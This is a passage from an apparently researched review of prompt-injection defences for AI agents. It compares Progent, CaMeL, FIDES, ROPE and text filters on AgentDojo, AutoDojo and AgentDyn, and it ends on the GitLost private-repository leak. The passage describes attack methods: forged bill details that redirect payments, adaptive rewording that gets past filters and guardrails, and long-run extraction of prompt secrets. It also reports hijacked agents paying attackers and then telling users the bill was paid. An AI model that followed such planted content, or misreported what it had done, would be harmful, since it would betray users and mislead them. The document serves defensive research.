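| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages, files) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking task, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while one attacker wants it to transfer as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Ordinary code then inspects the data to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection might fool the judge as well as the agent. The benchmark reports the share of user tasks the agent completes, with and without attacks, and the attack success rate.

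The standard attack places each attacker goal in one fixed template. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive ones. The main results for Progent, CaMeL and FIDES nevertheless come from fixed attacks:

| System | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | User tasks completed, without and with the defence |
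|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% |
| CaMeL | o3 | None with the defence, within its threat model | 84% and 77% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 cases and 0 cases | 84% and 50%, averaged over the four suites |

Progent's task figures come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). CaMeL's results come from Narisetty and colleagues, who describe its task figures as measured under attack. The task figures for Progent and FIDES were measured without attacks. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent. The tests used different models, attacks and policies, so the table does not rank the systems.

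Shi and colleagues measured Progent's 1.0% attack success rate while approving every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the result does not depend on Progent's guarantee about expansions. With updates switched off, the initial policy reduced attack success to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the language model wrote before the agent read any untrusted text. Refusing all expansions reduced attack success below 1.0%, and human review reduced it to zero.

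The finding that no injections succeeded against FIDES depends on how the data was labelled. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data does not know in advance where attacks will appear. The benchmark's automatic checks did count three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on. The researchers examined such cases by hand and concluded that none was a real injection, in part because their policies deliberately permitted some of the actions.

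Agents under these rules complete fewer tasks because many tasks require them to read something before they can decide what to do. In the banking suite, where about 44% of tasks are like this, the undefended agent completed 98.8% of tasks and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions inside, which the trusted-action policy is designed to prevent. An ordinary agent with the same policies but no hidden variables did even worse, completing 42% of tasks on average across the suites. CaMeL may also reduce task completion more than originally reported, since it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks in an adapted rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026).

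Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to systems like FIDES. Real agents without these defences often ask the user before they do anything important. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, requires approval for any tool call that does more than read. A benchmark that lets the undefended agent act freely leaves out these interruptions. They propose counting how many approvals an agent needs as well as how many tasks it finishes. They also built a version of FIDES in which the planning model receives the labels and policies and can plan around them. Without any approvals, this version completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

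AgentDojo's fixed attacks are becoming less useful as a test. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran the standard attack on two current models in the banking suite, with 20 pairs per model, and it never succeeded, even without a defence. A strict allowlist therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, but it reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Later versions of the benchmark contain more tests, such as the 949 pairs in *Bounded Agents* (2026), so counts from different papers may not be comparable.

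### Later designs

Several later systems examine the agent's plan before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT converts a CaMeL program into a model of all the paths it could take, and checks them against rules about the order of steps. For example, a rule might require the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of other work. CaMeLoT reports the faulty path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans. *SPA* (2026) also determines, before execution, how information will flow, and stops the run if a step fails instead of revising the plan.

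*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses the type checker of the programming language Scala to verify that agent-written code cannot leak private values. The agent can use the full language, whereas CaMeL limits it to a restricted Python in which it cannot define its own functions.

Planning in advance seems ill-suited to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, since they have to respond to what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by having the privileged model write a program with branches for different situations. A quarantined model examines the screenshots, and a further check stops the run if that model's observations suggest an attack.

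Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap when several CaMeL agents work together. Each agent trusts the request it receives, but another agent may have put untrusted text into that request. The text then becomes trusted even though both agents follow CaMeL's rules. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that the tags survive the transfer. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The gap therefore seldom mattered for the benchmark's fixed attacks, though an attacker who knew about it could target it.

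ROPE makes the largest change, because it neither fixes the plan in advance nor rejects all outside data. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, begin with a list of tools that can change something or send data out, and of the arguments through which an attacker could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each task, a language model reads the user's request and some facts about the account, but no outside text. It then decides where each sensitive value may come from. Acceptable origins include:

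- the user's own request;
- a source that the user named and whose identity the platform can verify;
- the user's protected records, such as a list of completed orders.

The agent can then call tools in any order. Before a call that matters, ordinary code checks that each of these values appears in full in an acceptable source. If the user says to follow Alice's email, the agent may use an account number from a message that the platform has verified as hers, but not from a stranger's message that claims to come from Alice, however convincing it is.

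Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, it completed 6.7% of tasks. That last result comes from a competing team using a weaker model, but it suggests that Progent reduces task completion only slightly on AgentDojo partly because the user's requests there already contain much of what the agent needs.

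ROPE depends on honest tools and on platforms verifying identities correctly. And if Alice forwards a stranger's invoice, the account number in it would presumably count as coming from Alice.

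## How the defences fare against attackers who adapt

The main results for Progent, CaMeL and FIDES come from fixed attacks, but a real attacker whose text fails will write something else. Several teams have tested defences with attacks that change in response to the defence. Text-level defences mostly did far worse than they had against fixed attacks. The few action-level defences tested mostly still worked, though they have faced weaker attackers so far.

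### Why a static attack overstates protection

A static test reports the average success rate of a fixed set of injection texts against the defended agent. An attacker can write texts outside that set and needs only one that is likely to succeed. If a filter blocks 99 of 100 known texts, its static attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the kind of text it misses can use that kind every time.

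Developers also tend to train classifiers and models on collections of past attacks, then test them on similar ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this invites overfitting, in which a defence learns the examples but doesn't generalise to new attacks. They found that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the weakest against a new attack.

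The same thing happened earlier in image recognition. Researchers proposed many defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and others regularly broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. One study broke thirteen defences whose designers had already run adaptive tests, which suggests that how convincing such a test is depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

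A low success rate for static attacks may also have little to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, so almost any defence added to that model would appear to work.

In 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Their adaptive attacks got past each defence more than half of the time.

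### Twelve defences against a strong attacker

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve published defences. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers allowed attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take.

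The study used four kinds of attacker. One computed changes from the model's internal values, another was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and a third was an automated search. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers picked the attackers they expected to do best against each defence, and checked the successes by hand to rule out scoring errors.

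| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Classify text | Above 90% each |
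| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Known-answer detection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |

The defences had done much better in static tests. Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The people in the contest did better than the automated attackers. Together they beat all 40 of the contest's challenges, while the automated search attempted a subset of them and succeeded in 69% of cases.

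Several features of the study limit how far these numbers apply to a working product. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, not prompt injection. For StruQ, an attack counted as successful if the model printed a fixed phrase. The automated search used against the classifiers received their confidence scores after each try, which an outsider would not normally see. Each defence was tested on the benchmark its designers had used, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. For example, PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is safer than Prompt Guard in general.

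The spotlighting result applies only to delimiters, so it does not reveal how datamarking or encoding would fare.

Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attacks. But they argue that a company should not rely on one to stop a determined attacker. None of the twelve defences in the study were action-level defences, so the study provides no evidence for or against Progent, CaMeL or FIDES.

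### AutoDojo and a weaker attacker

AutoDojo tests both kinds of defence with an attacker closer to the outsider who opens an issue. The attacker can place text in something the agent will read, and it learns only how many times that text succeeded. It cannot see the model's internals, the agent's reasoning or the defence, and it does not know what the user will ask. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, revises the text over six rounds. Each text has to work across different user requests, because a real attacker cannot tailor text to a request they have not seen.

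Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. They used three of AgentDojo's four suites, with 57 user tasks and 389 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. They left out the workspace suite because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in about half of its cases.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model on which the differences are easiest to see. "Tasks completed" measures utility when there is no attack.

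| Defence | Type | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder not to obey the content | Text-level | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | Text-level | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard | Text-level | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Text-level | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Text-level | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
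| DataFilter | Text-level | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Action-level | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Action-level, with a model's judgement | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Action-level | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Action-level | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. DataFilter, a language model that deletes suspected instructions, let through 12.6% of static attacks and 33.4% of adaptive ones. Reminders, delimiters and Prompt Guard gave little protection even against static attacks.

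In some rows the adaptive rate is lower than the static one because Ma and colleagues required each reported injection to be new, even when an existing text worked better. A real attacker would use the better text, so for a defence with both figures, the higher one is the fairer estimate, and even that may be too low.

Among the action-level defences, only DRIFT became noticeably worse. It plans which tool calls a task needs, then uses a language model to check whether instructions in the content conflict with the user's task. The attack success rate against it more than doubled on all five models, but never exceeded 9.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to the language model, which has the same weakness as a text filter. Progent also uses a language model, but ordinary code enforces its rules.

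The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of defence. With no defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. With PIGuard, they succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 0.8% on Haiku. Newer models can still need more protection than a filter provides. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the static attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without a defence and never with PIGuard, but the adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 8.2% of cases.

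### What protection costs in completed tasks

The filters that looked strongest in static tests made the agent much less useful. PIGuard cut the share of tasks DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The filters delete sentences from what the agent reads, including some with information it needs.

CaMeL had the best security and the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced completed tasks from 70.2% to 40.4%, although only 1.8% of adaptive attacks had succeeded against that model without any defence. A company using that model would lose nearly 30 percentage points of task completion to prevent attacks that rarely succeed in this test. That might still be worthwhile for an agent that can make large payments, but probably not for one that sorts issues. Progent reduced task completion by between 3.5 and 10.6 points, depending on the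 model.

As in ROPE's own tests, Progent's low cost did not carry over to AgentDyn. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| PIGuard | 25.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI | 1.7% | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

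An agent that completes almost no tasks gives an attacker few openings, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of good design when utility is also very low. Progent and ProtectAI both show this pattern on AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies for each suite. They cite the benchmark's designers, who found that CaMeL completed none of the tasks and let through none of the attacks.

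ROPE performs best in this table, with attacks almost never succeeding and utility nearly intact. But Xinhang Ma is the first author of both ROPE and AutoDojo, and the papers share other authors. The papers also report unfavourable results for ROPE, such as 6.4% static attack success on AgentDojo, but a separate team should still repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

The low attack success rates against action-level defences call for caution for two further reasons. First, Ma and colleagues ran each test once and warn against reading anything into small differences. Progent's 8.2% and 7.7% correspond to about 32 and 30 successes out of 389. Second, to save money, they adapted the attacks to versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper model for planning, then measured success against versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who adapted to the GPT-4o versions might do better.

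AutoDojo's attack budget was also small. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 26.0% of the time after two rounds of revision, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against PIGuard in *The Attacker Moves Second*, though they used a different setup and had more resources and more information about the defence. Their paper is therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, while AutoDojo's results are closer to what to expect from a casual one.

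### A small test of Progent

Before AutoDojo, Progent's designers had run adaptive tests. They attacked the language model that updates Progent's rules, and the attack success rate stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues took the same approach with a different agent, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, ran everything three times, and had the same small model write Progent's rules.

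| Suite | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced attack success to about a sixth, and adapting the attack did not raise it. The undefended agent ignored every injection in the workspace suite, so that suite adds nothing to this comparison. Without it, the mean attack success rates would be 38.7% with no defence, 6.4% with Progent and 4.0% with Progent under adaptive attack. The pattern is the same, but more attacks get past Progent than the headline figures suggest.

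This result is limited evidence about Progent's limits because Narisetty and colleagues tested only one type of adaptive injection, which they wrote by hand. They suspect that fitting it to the rule-writing model made it less persuasive to the agent, so the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% may only mean that the adaptive attack was weaker. They did not try an attack computed from the model's internals, or one that needs only the tools the rules already permit.

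Progent also lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task with Progent as without it.

Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent-security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they had a commercial interest in a favourable result. They describe their finding as consistent with action-level defences being harder to beat, but not as proof. AutoDojo's figures for Progent on five models are also low, which makes that reading somewhat more likely.

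### Nine configurations and a secret in the prompt

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how defences hold up over a much longer attack. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking language model then tried to extract them, sending the chatbot ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attacker and chatbot, with its safety filters switched off.

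The nine configurations were no defence, each of the six defences alone, all six together, and all but the output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1 and called a score of 0.9 or more critical, which in practice meant that all three secrets had appeared.

| Defence | First critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of messages by fixed patterns and a classifier | Round 39 |
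| Rules against revealing secrets | Round 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Prompt that ranks the system's instructions above the user's | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the main prompt | Round 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | None in 500 rounds |

After 25 rounds, none of the single defences had leaked critically, so a short test would have made five weak defences look fairly strong. For a long time the attacker obtained nothing or a few harmless phrases, and then obtained the secrets in a single round.

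Deep and colleagues tested the output filter three times alone and three times in combination with other defences, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so the paper's count may be per configuration.) When they removed the filter from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none of these leaks scored above 0.10, which is too low to include a secret. The remaining defences therefore limited the damage together, even though each had failed alone.

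The output filter's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring both search replies for known strings. A reply that gave away a secret in reworded or encoded form could get past the filter, and the scoring would not count it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The experiment does show that a persistent attacker could not get an exact string past ordinary code written to block it.

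The test was also limited to direct injection, since the attacker was the user, and to a chatbot without tools. Like GitHub's fixed content checks, this kind of filter would stop the issue-sorting agent from leaking a token but not the prose of an internal design document. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

### A hardened prompt and a solver's answer

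A defence can greatly reduce attacks without coming close to eliminating them. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies this in a simple setting. A solver like the one in Progent checks a logical formula, separate code verifies the result, and a language model reports the answer to the user. The attacker puts an injection in the formula, or in a note beside it, to make the model report the opposite answer.

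Five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, each received four fixed injection texts, for a total of 480 trials, and the attack succeeded in 61% of them. The researchers then hardened the prompt by telling the models that the formula and notes were untrusted and that the verified result had priority. The success rate fell to 14%.

The benefit varied widely between models. The attack success rate fell from 28% to 1% for Qwen 2.5, from 91% to 26% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 54% to 24% for Llama 3.1. A developer who tested the hardened prompt only on Qwen might conclude that it had solved the problem.

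Huang and Deng next wrote two injections with the hardened prompt in mind. The first succeeded 43% of the time, down from 64% under the original prompt, and the second succeeded 22% of the time, down from 75%. The hardening still helped, but much less against the first text than the earlier drop to 14% would have led us to expect. This was a mild form of adaptation, because the researchers wrote each text once and did not revise it after seeing the results.

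In about half of the successful attacks, the model stated the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Hardening the prompt barely changed that share. A monitor that checked only whether the model had quoted the right result would miss all of these cases.

In this setting, having ordinary code print the answer that follows from the verified result fixes the problem completely. This works because the answer is a yes or no that code can compute. There is no equivalent fix when the output is a helpful comment on a bug report.

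### Rates for frontier models

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old. For stronger models, the main public figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports on testing that accompany its releases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give these rates:

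| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
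| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |

Within a single test, attack success rates clearly trend downward, for example from 5.5% to 2.0% in the test from Gray Swan, an outside security company. Rates from different tests cannot be safely compared. Opus 4.6 has a lower rate for coding than the later Opus 4.8, but this is more likely because Opus 4.8 faced a harder test than because it is a weaker model.

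A model's resistance to injection can also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, more than half of the attacks eventually succeeded, even with safeguards. The coding result alone would mislead a buyer who wants an agent that clicks through websites.

Opus 5's result for browser agents, from July 2026, is the strongest in the table. Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but the true success rate across similar scenarios could still be 2% or 3%. The Decoder also notes that the near-immunity applies in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

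Summaries can hide mixed results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for putting this under a reassuring headline. Both can be true, because Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests, which is worse than one of its predecessors.

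### How a low rate grows with repeated attempts

Several of these rates rise steeply with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. It shrinks quickly as n grows:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
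|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

Applying the formula in reverse converts Opus 5's 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts to about 0.13% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have roughly a 13% chance of success in 100 attempts and a 74% chance in 1,000.

These projections assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is seldom true of real attacks. A 5% success rate for single attempts across many scenarios could mean that every scenario has a 5% risk at each attempt, in which case 100 attempts would break 99.4% of them. It could also mean that 5% of the scenarios always fail and the rest never do, in which case 100 attempts would still break only 5%.

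If the risk varies between scenarios but stays constant within each one, the formula applied to the average risk gives an upper limit on the attack success rate. For Opus 4.5, for example, the result for the first ten attempts is equivalent to a steady risk of about 4% per attempt, but the next 90 are equivalent to only about 0.65% per attempt in the surviving cases, because attacks had already succeeded in the easy ones. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the formula predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

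Learning has the opposite effect. An adaptive attacker's hundredth attempt may be much better than the first, so the risk per attempt can rise within a single scenario. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, the defence that lasted longest kept its secrets for more than 2,700 messages before leaking them. Anyone who had estimated p from the first thousand messages and applied the formula would have expected almost no risk.

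## Which classes of injection remain under strict rules

The adaptive attacks described so far mostly try to get past a defence. An attacker can also stay within the defence's rules if they permit something harmful. Four classes of injection do this: content that legitimately steers the task, harm through a permitted channel, harm that consists only of text, and leaks through the agent's behaviour. An attack can belong to more than one class.

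### Content that steers the task

People often ask an agent to act on something they have not read. If a user tells an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the amount and the account number come from the file. Anyone who can change the file can therefore choose the account, and an agent that pays the bill has carried out the request as the user worded it.

Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, their benchmark of adaptive attacks, to study how much this matters. They sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand into three types:

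- **Fully specified:** The request names the action and all its details, such as a change of address with the new address written out.
- **Parameter-open:** The request names the action but leaves at least one detail, such as the amount or the recipient, to outside content. Paying a bill from a file is of this type.
- **Action-open:** The request leaves the choice of action to outside content. For example, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address.

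With no defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded more often the more the user had left open:

| Type of request | User tasks | Attack cases | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 17 | 127 | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Parameter-open | 36 | 238 | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| Action-open | 4 | 24 | 87.5% | 83.3% |

The action-open figures rest on very little data. The 87.5% is 21 successes in 24 cases from only four user tasks, three of them in the Slack suite and none in the travel suite. Some of the difference between the types could therefore come from differences between the suites. In the banking suite, the only one with all three types, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of action-open cases, 23.2% of parameter-open cases and 13.9% of fully specified ones. The order is the same, but the banking suite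 has just one action-open task.

Results are more mixed on AgentDyn, the newer benchmark, which has twelve action-open tasks. In its GitHub and shopping suites, attack success on fully specified requests never exceeded 25.4% and 15.3% respectively, whatever the defence or attack, but it reached 77.8% in both suites on action-open requests. The suite of everyday tasks did not show this pattern, and attacks there on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time for every type of request. Ma and colleagues found in the logs that the agent made much the same series of tool calls in that suite whatever the user had asked, and so encountered a similar amount of injected text, which they suggest explains the result. If they are right, open requests are riskier partly because they usually lead the agent to read more.

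### Why filters fail most on open requests

Against the fixed attack, the filters PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter brought attack success below 5% on fully specified requests and at least halved it on the other request types. Adaptive attacks raised success on action-open requests to between 46% and 54% against all three filters, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Against PIGuard, they succeeded on 54.2% of action-open requests and 17.3% of fully specified ones. Against ProtectAI, the action-open rate was more than eleven times the fully specified rate.

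These filters look for text that reads like an instruction. If the user asks for a specific action, an attacker who wants a different one has to make the agent depart from the request, and text that does this tends to look like an instruction. But if the user tells the agent to take the action or its details from the content, the attacker can use ordinary content that doesn't read like an instruction. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the attacker only needs a bill with the wrong account number.

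Ma and colleagues traced one run of this kind, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and PIGuard as the filter. PIGuard removed almost all of the fixed injection from the file, leaving the agent nothing to act on. The adapted version contained no sentence that read as an explicit instruction, so PIGuard let the whole file through. The agent paid the attacker and then told the user it had paid the bill.

A more accurate filter of the same kind would not help much. A bill has to state whom to pay and how much, so a filter that removed payment details would make it useless. An accounts clerk has the same difficulty with a forged invoice, and deals with it by comparing the account number with the supplier's earlier ones. A filter that scores sentences cannot make that check because it has no information from outside the document.

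### What action-level rules refuse in exchange

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE did much better. Under both fixed and adaptive attacks, success stayed at or below 11% for every type of request.

Progent and DRIFT work out which tools a task needs from the user's request. If the request names no action, they often permit only tools that read. An agent told to do everything on a to-do list can then read the list but can't carry out the tasks on it. These rules block a payment that an attacker adds to the list, however it is phrased, but they also block the user's own payments unless the rules are expanded. Part of the protection on requests that name no action therefore comes from not doing what the user asked, which probably helps explain why Progent completed so few tasks on AgentDyn.

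Paying a bill from a file is harder for these systems, because the user did ask for a payment. A rule that only lists tools has to permit the payment tool, and the attacker needs no other. The rule has to consider the account number as well, and the designs treat it differently:

- FIDES, under its trusted-action policy, refuses the payment if the account number came from untrusted text. It would refuse an honest bill from the same file too.
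- CaMeL tags the account number with its source, and its policy can require the user to confirm the payment.
- ROPE accepts the account number if it appears in a source that the user named and the platform can verify. A bill that someone has altered inside a verified source would pass.

The surest remedy is for the user to supply the missing details. If a request states the amount and the account to pay, a rule can restrict the agent to that payment. But the user then has to open the bill and copy out the numbers, which is most of the job. Ma and colleagues observe that typical requests fall into the less specified types, because people delegate to avoid spelling everything out.

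Having the agent ask when a request is unclear can be a compromise, but it adds a risk. *ASPI*, a 2026 study cited by Ma and colleagues, found that agents become much more susceptible to injection when they are seeking clarification. Lists of approved payees and caps on amounts limit the loss without involving the model, but they can only block payments to a supplier that the company has never paid before.

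### GitLost and harm through a permitted channel

The issue-sorting agent must be able to post comments. A rule that permits comments on public issues also permits a comment that contains private data, unless another rule restricts comments based on where their text came from. GitHub warned in March 2026 that a hijacked agent could encode secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitLost, which Noma Security disclosed on 6 July 2026, publicly demonstrated that risk.

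Levi, who leads Noma's research, describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, and it could post a comment in reply and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague. The agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the same run targeted a third repository, which had no README.

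Noma owned all the repositories in this test, so no real organisation lost anything, and the private README held only a couple of lines. Levi reports testing variations repeatedly before the attack worked but gives no count, so the success rate is unknown. The attack also needed someone to assign the issue, which a stranger cannot normally do, though an organisation may have automated that step. Levi says other triggers worked the same way.

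The test also doesn't show whether GitHub's default author filter would have stopped a real stranger. That filter covers what the agent reads through its GitHub tools, but a workflow can insert an issue's text directly into the prompt. A company that wants its agent to answer strangers would have to relax the filter anyway.

### Was strict mode on?

The published accounts of GitLost do not establish whether the workflow ran in strict mode, but it probably did. The settings Levi published with the test do not mention strict mode, which is on by default. The workflow also ran on a public repository, where a workflow compiled without strict mode should fail.

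Two details make this less certain. The defaults may have been different in the version Noma used. The published settings also have no network section, and GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether strict mode allows that.

The answer may matter less than it seems, because the settings look like those strict mode is meant to produce. The agent had read-only permissions on its own repository, and the only change it could request was a comment. GitHub notes that its configuration rules determine which channels exist but do not constrain how components use them over time. Strict mode's checks on write permissions and network domains would not have blocked a comment.

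The compiled workflow contained two policies in the gateway to the tool servers. One controlled which repositories the agent could read and how trusted their content had to be. The other controlled the agent's output and was set to accept everything. Neither compared the text of the comment with the private file the agent had just read.

A guardrail based on a model's judgement also failed. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the planted request when it stood alone but complied after a small change in wording. It is unclear whether "guardrail" here means only the agent's own training or also GitHub's threat-detection job. If the job ran, it failed to stop the comment. Expert Insights identifies the model as GitHub Copilot, but the published settings list Claude Opus 4.6.

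### Product flaw or misconfiguration

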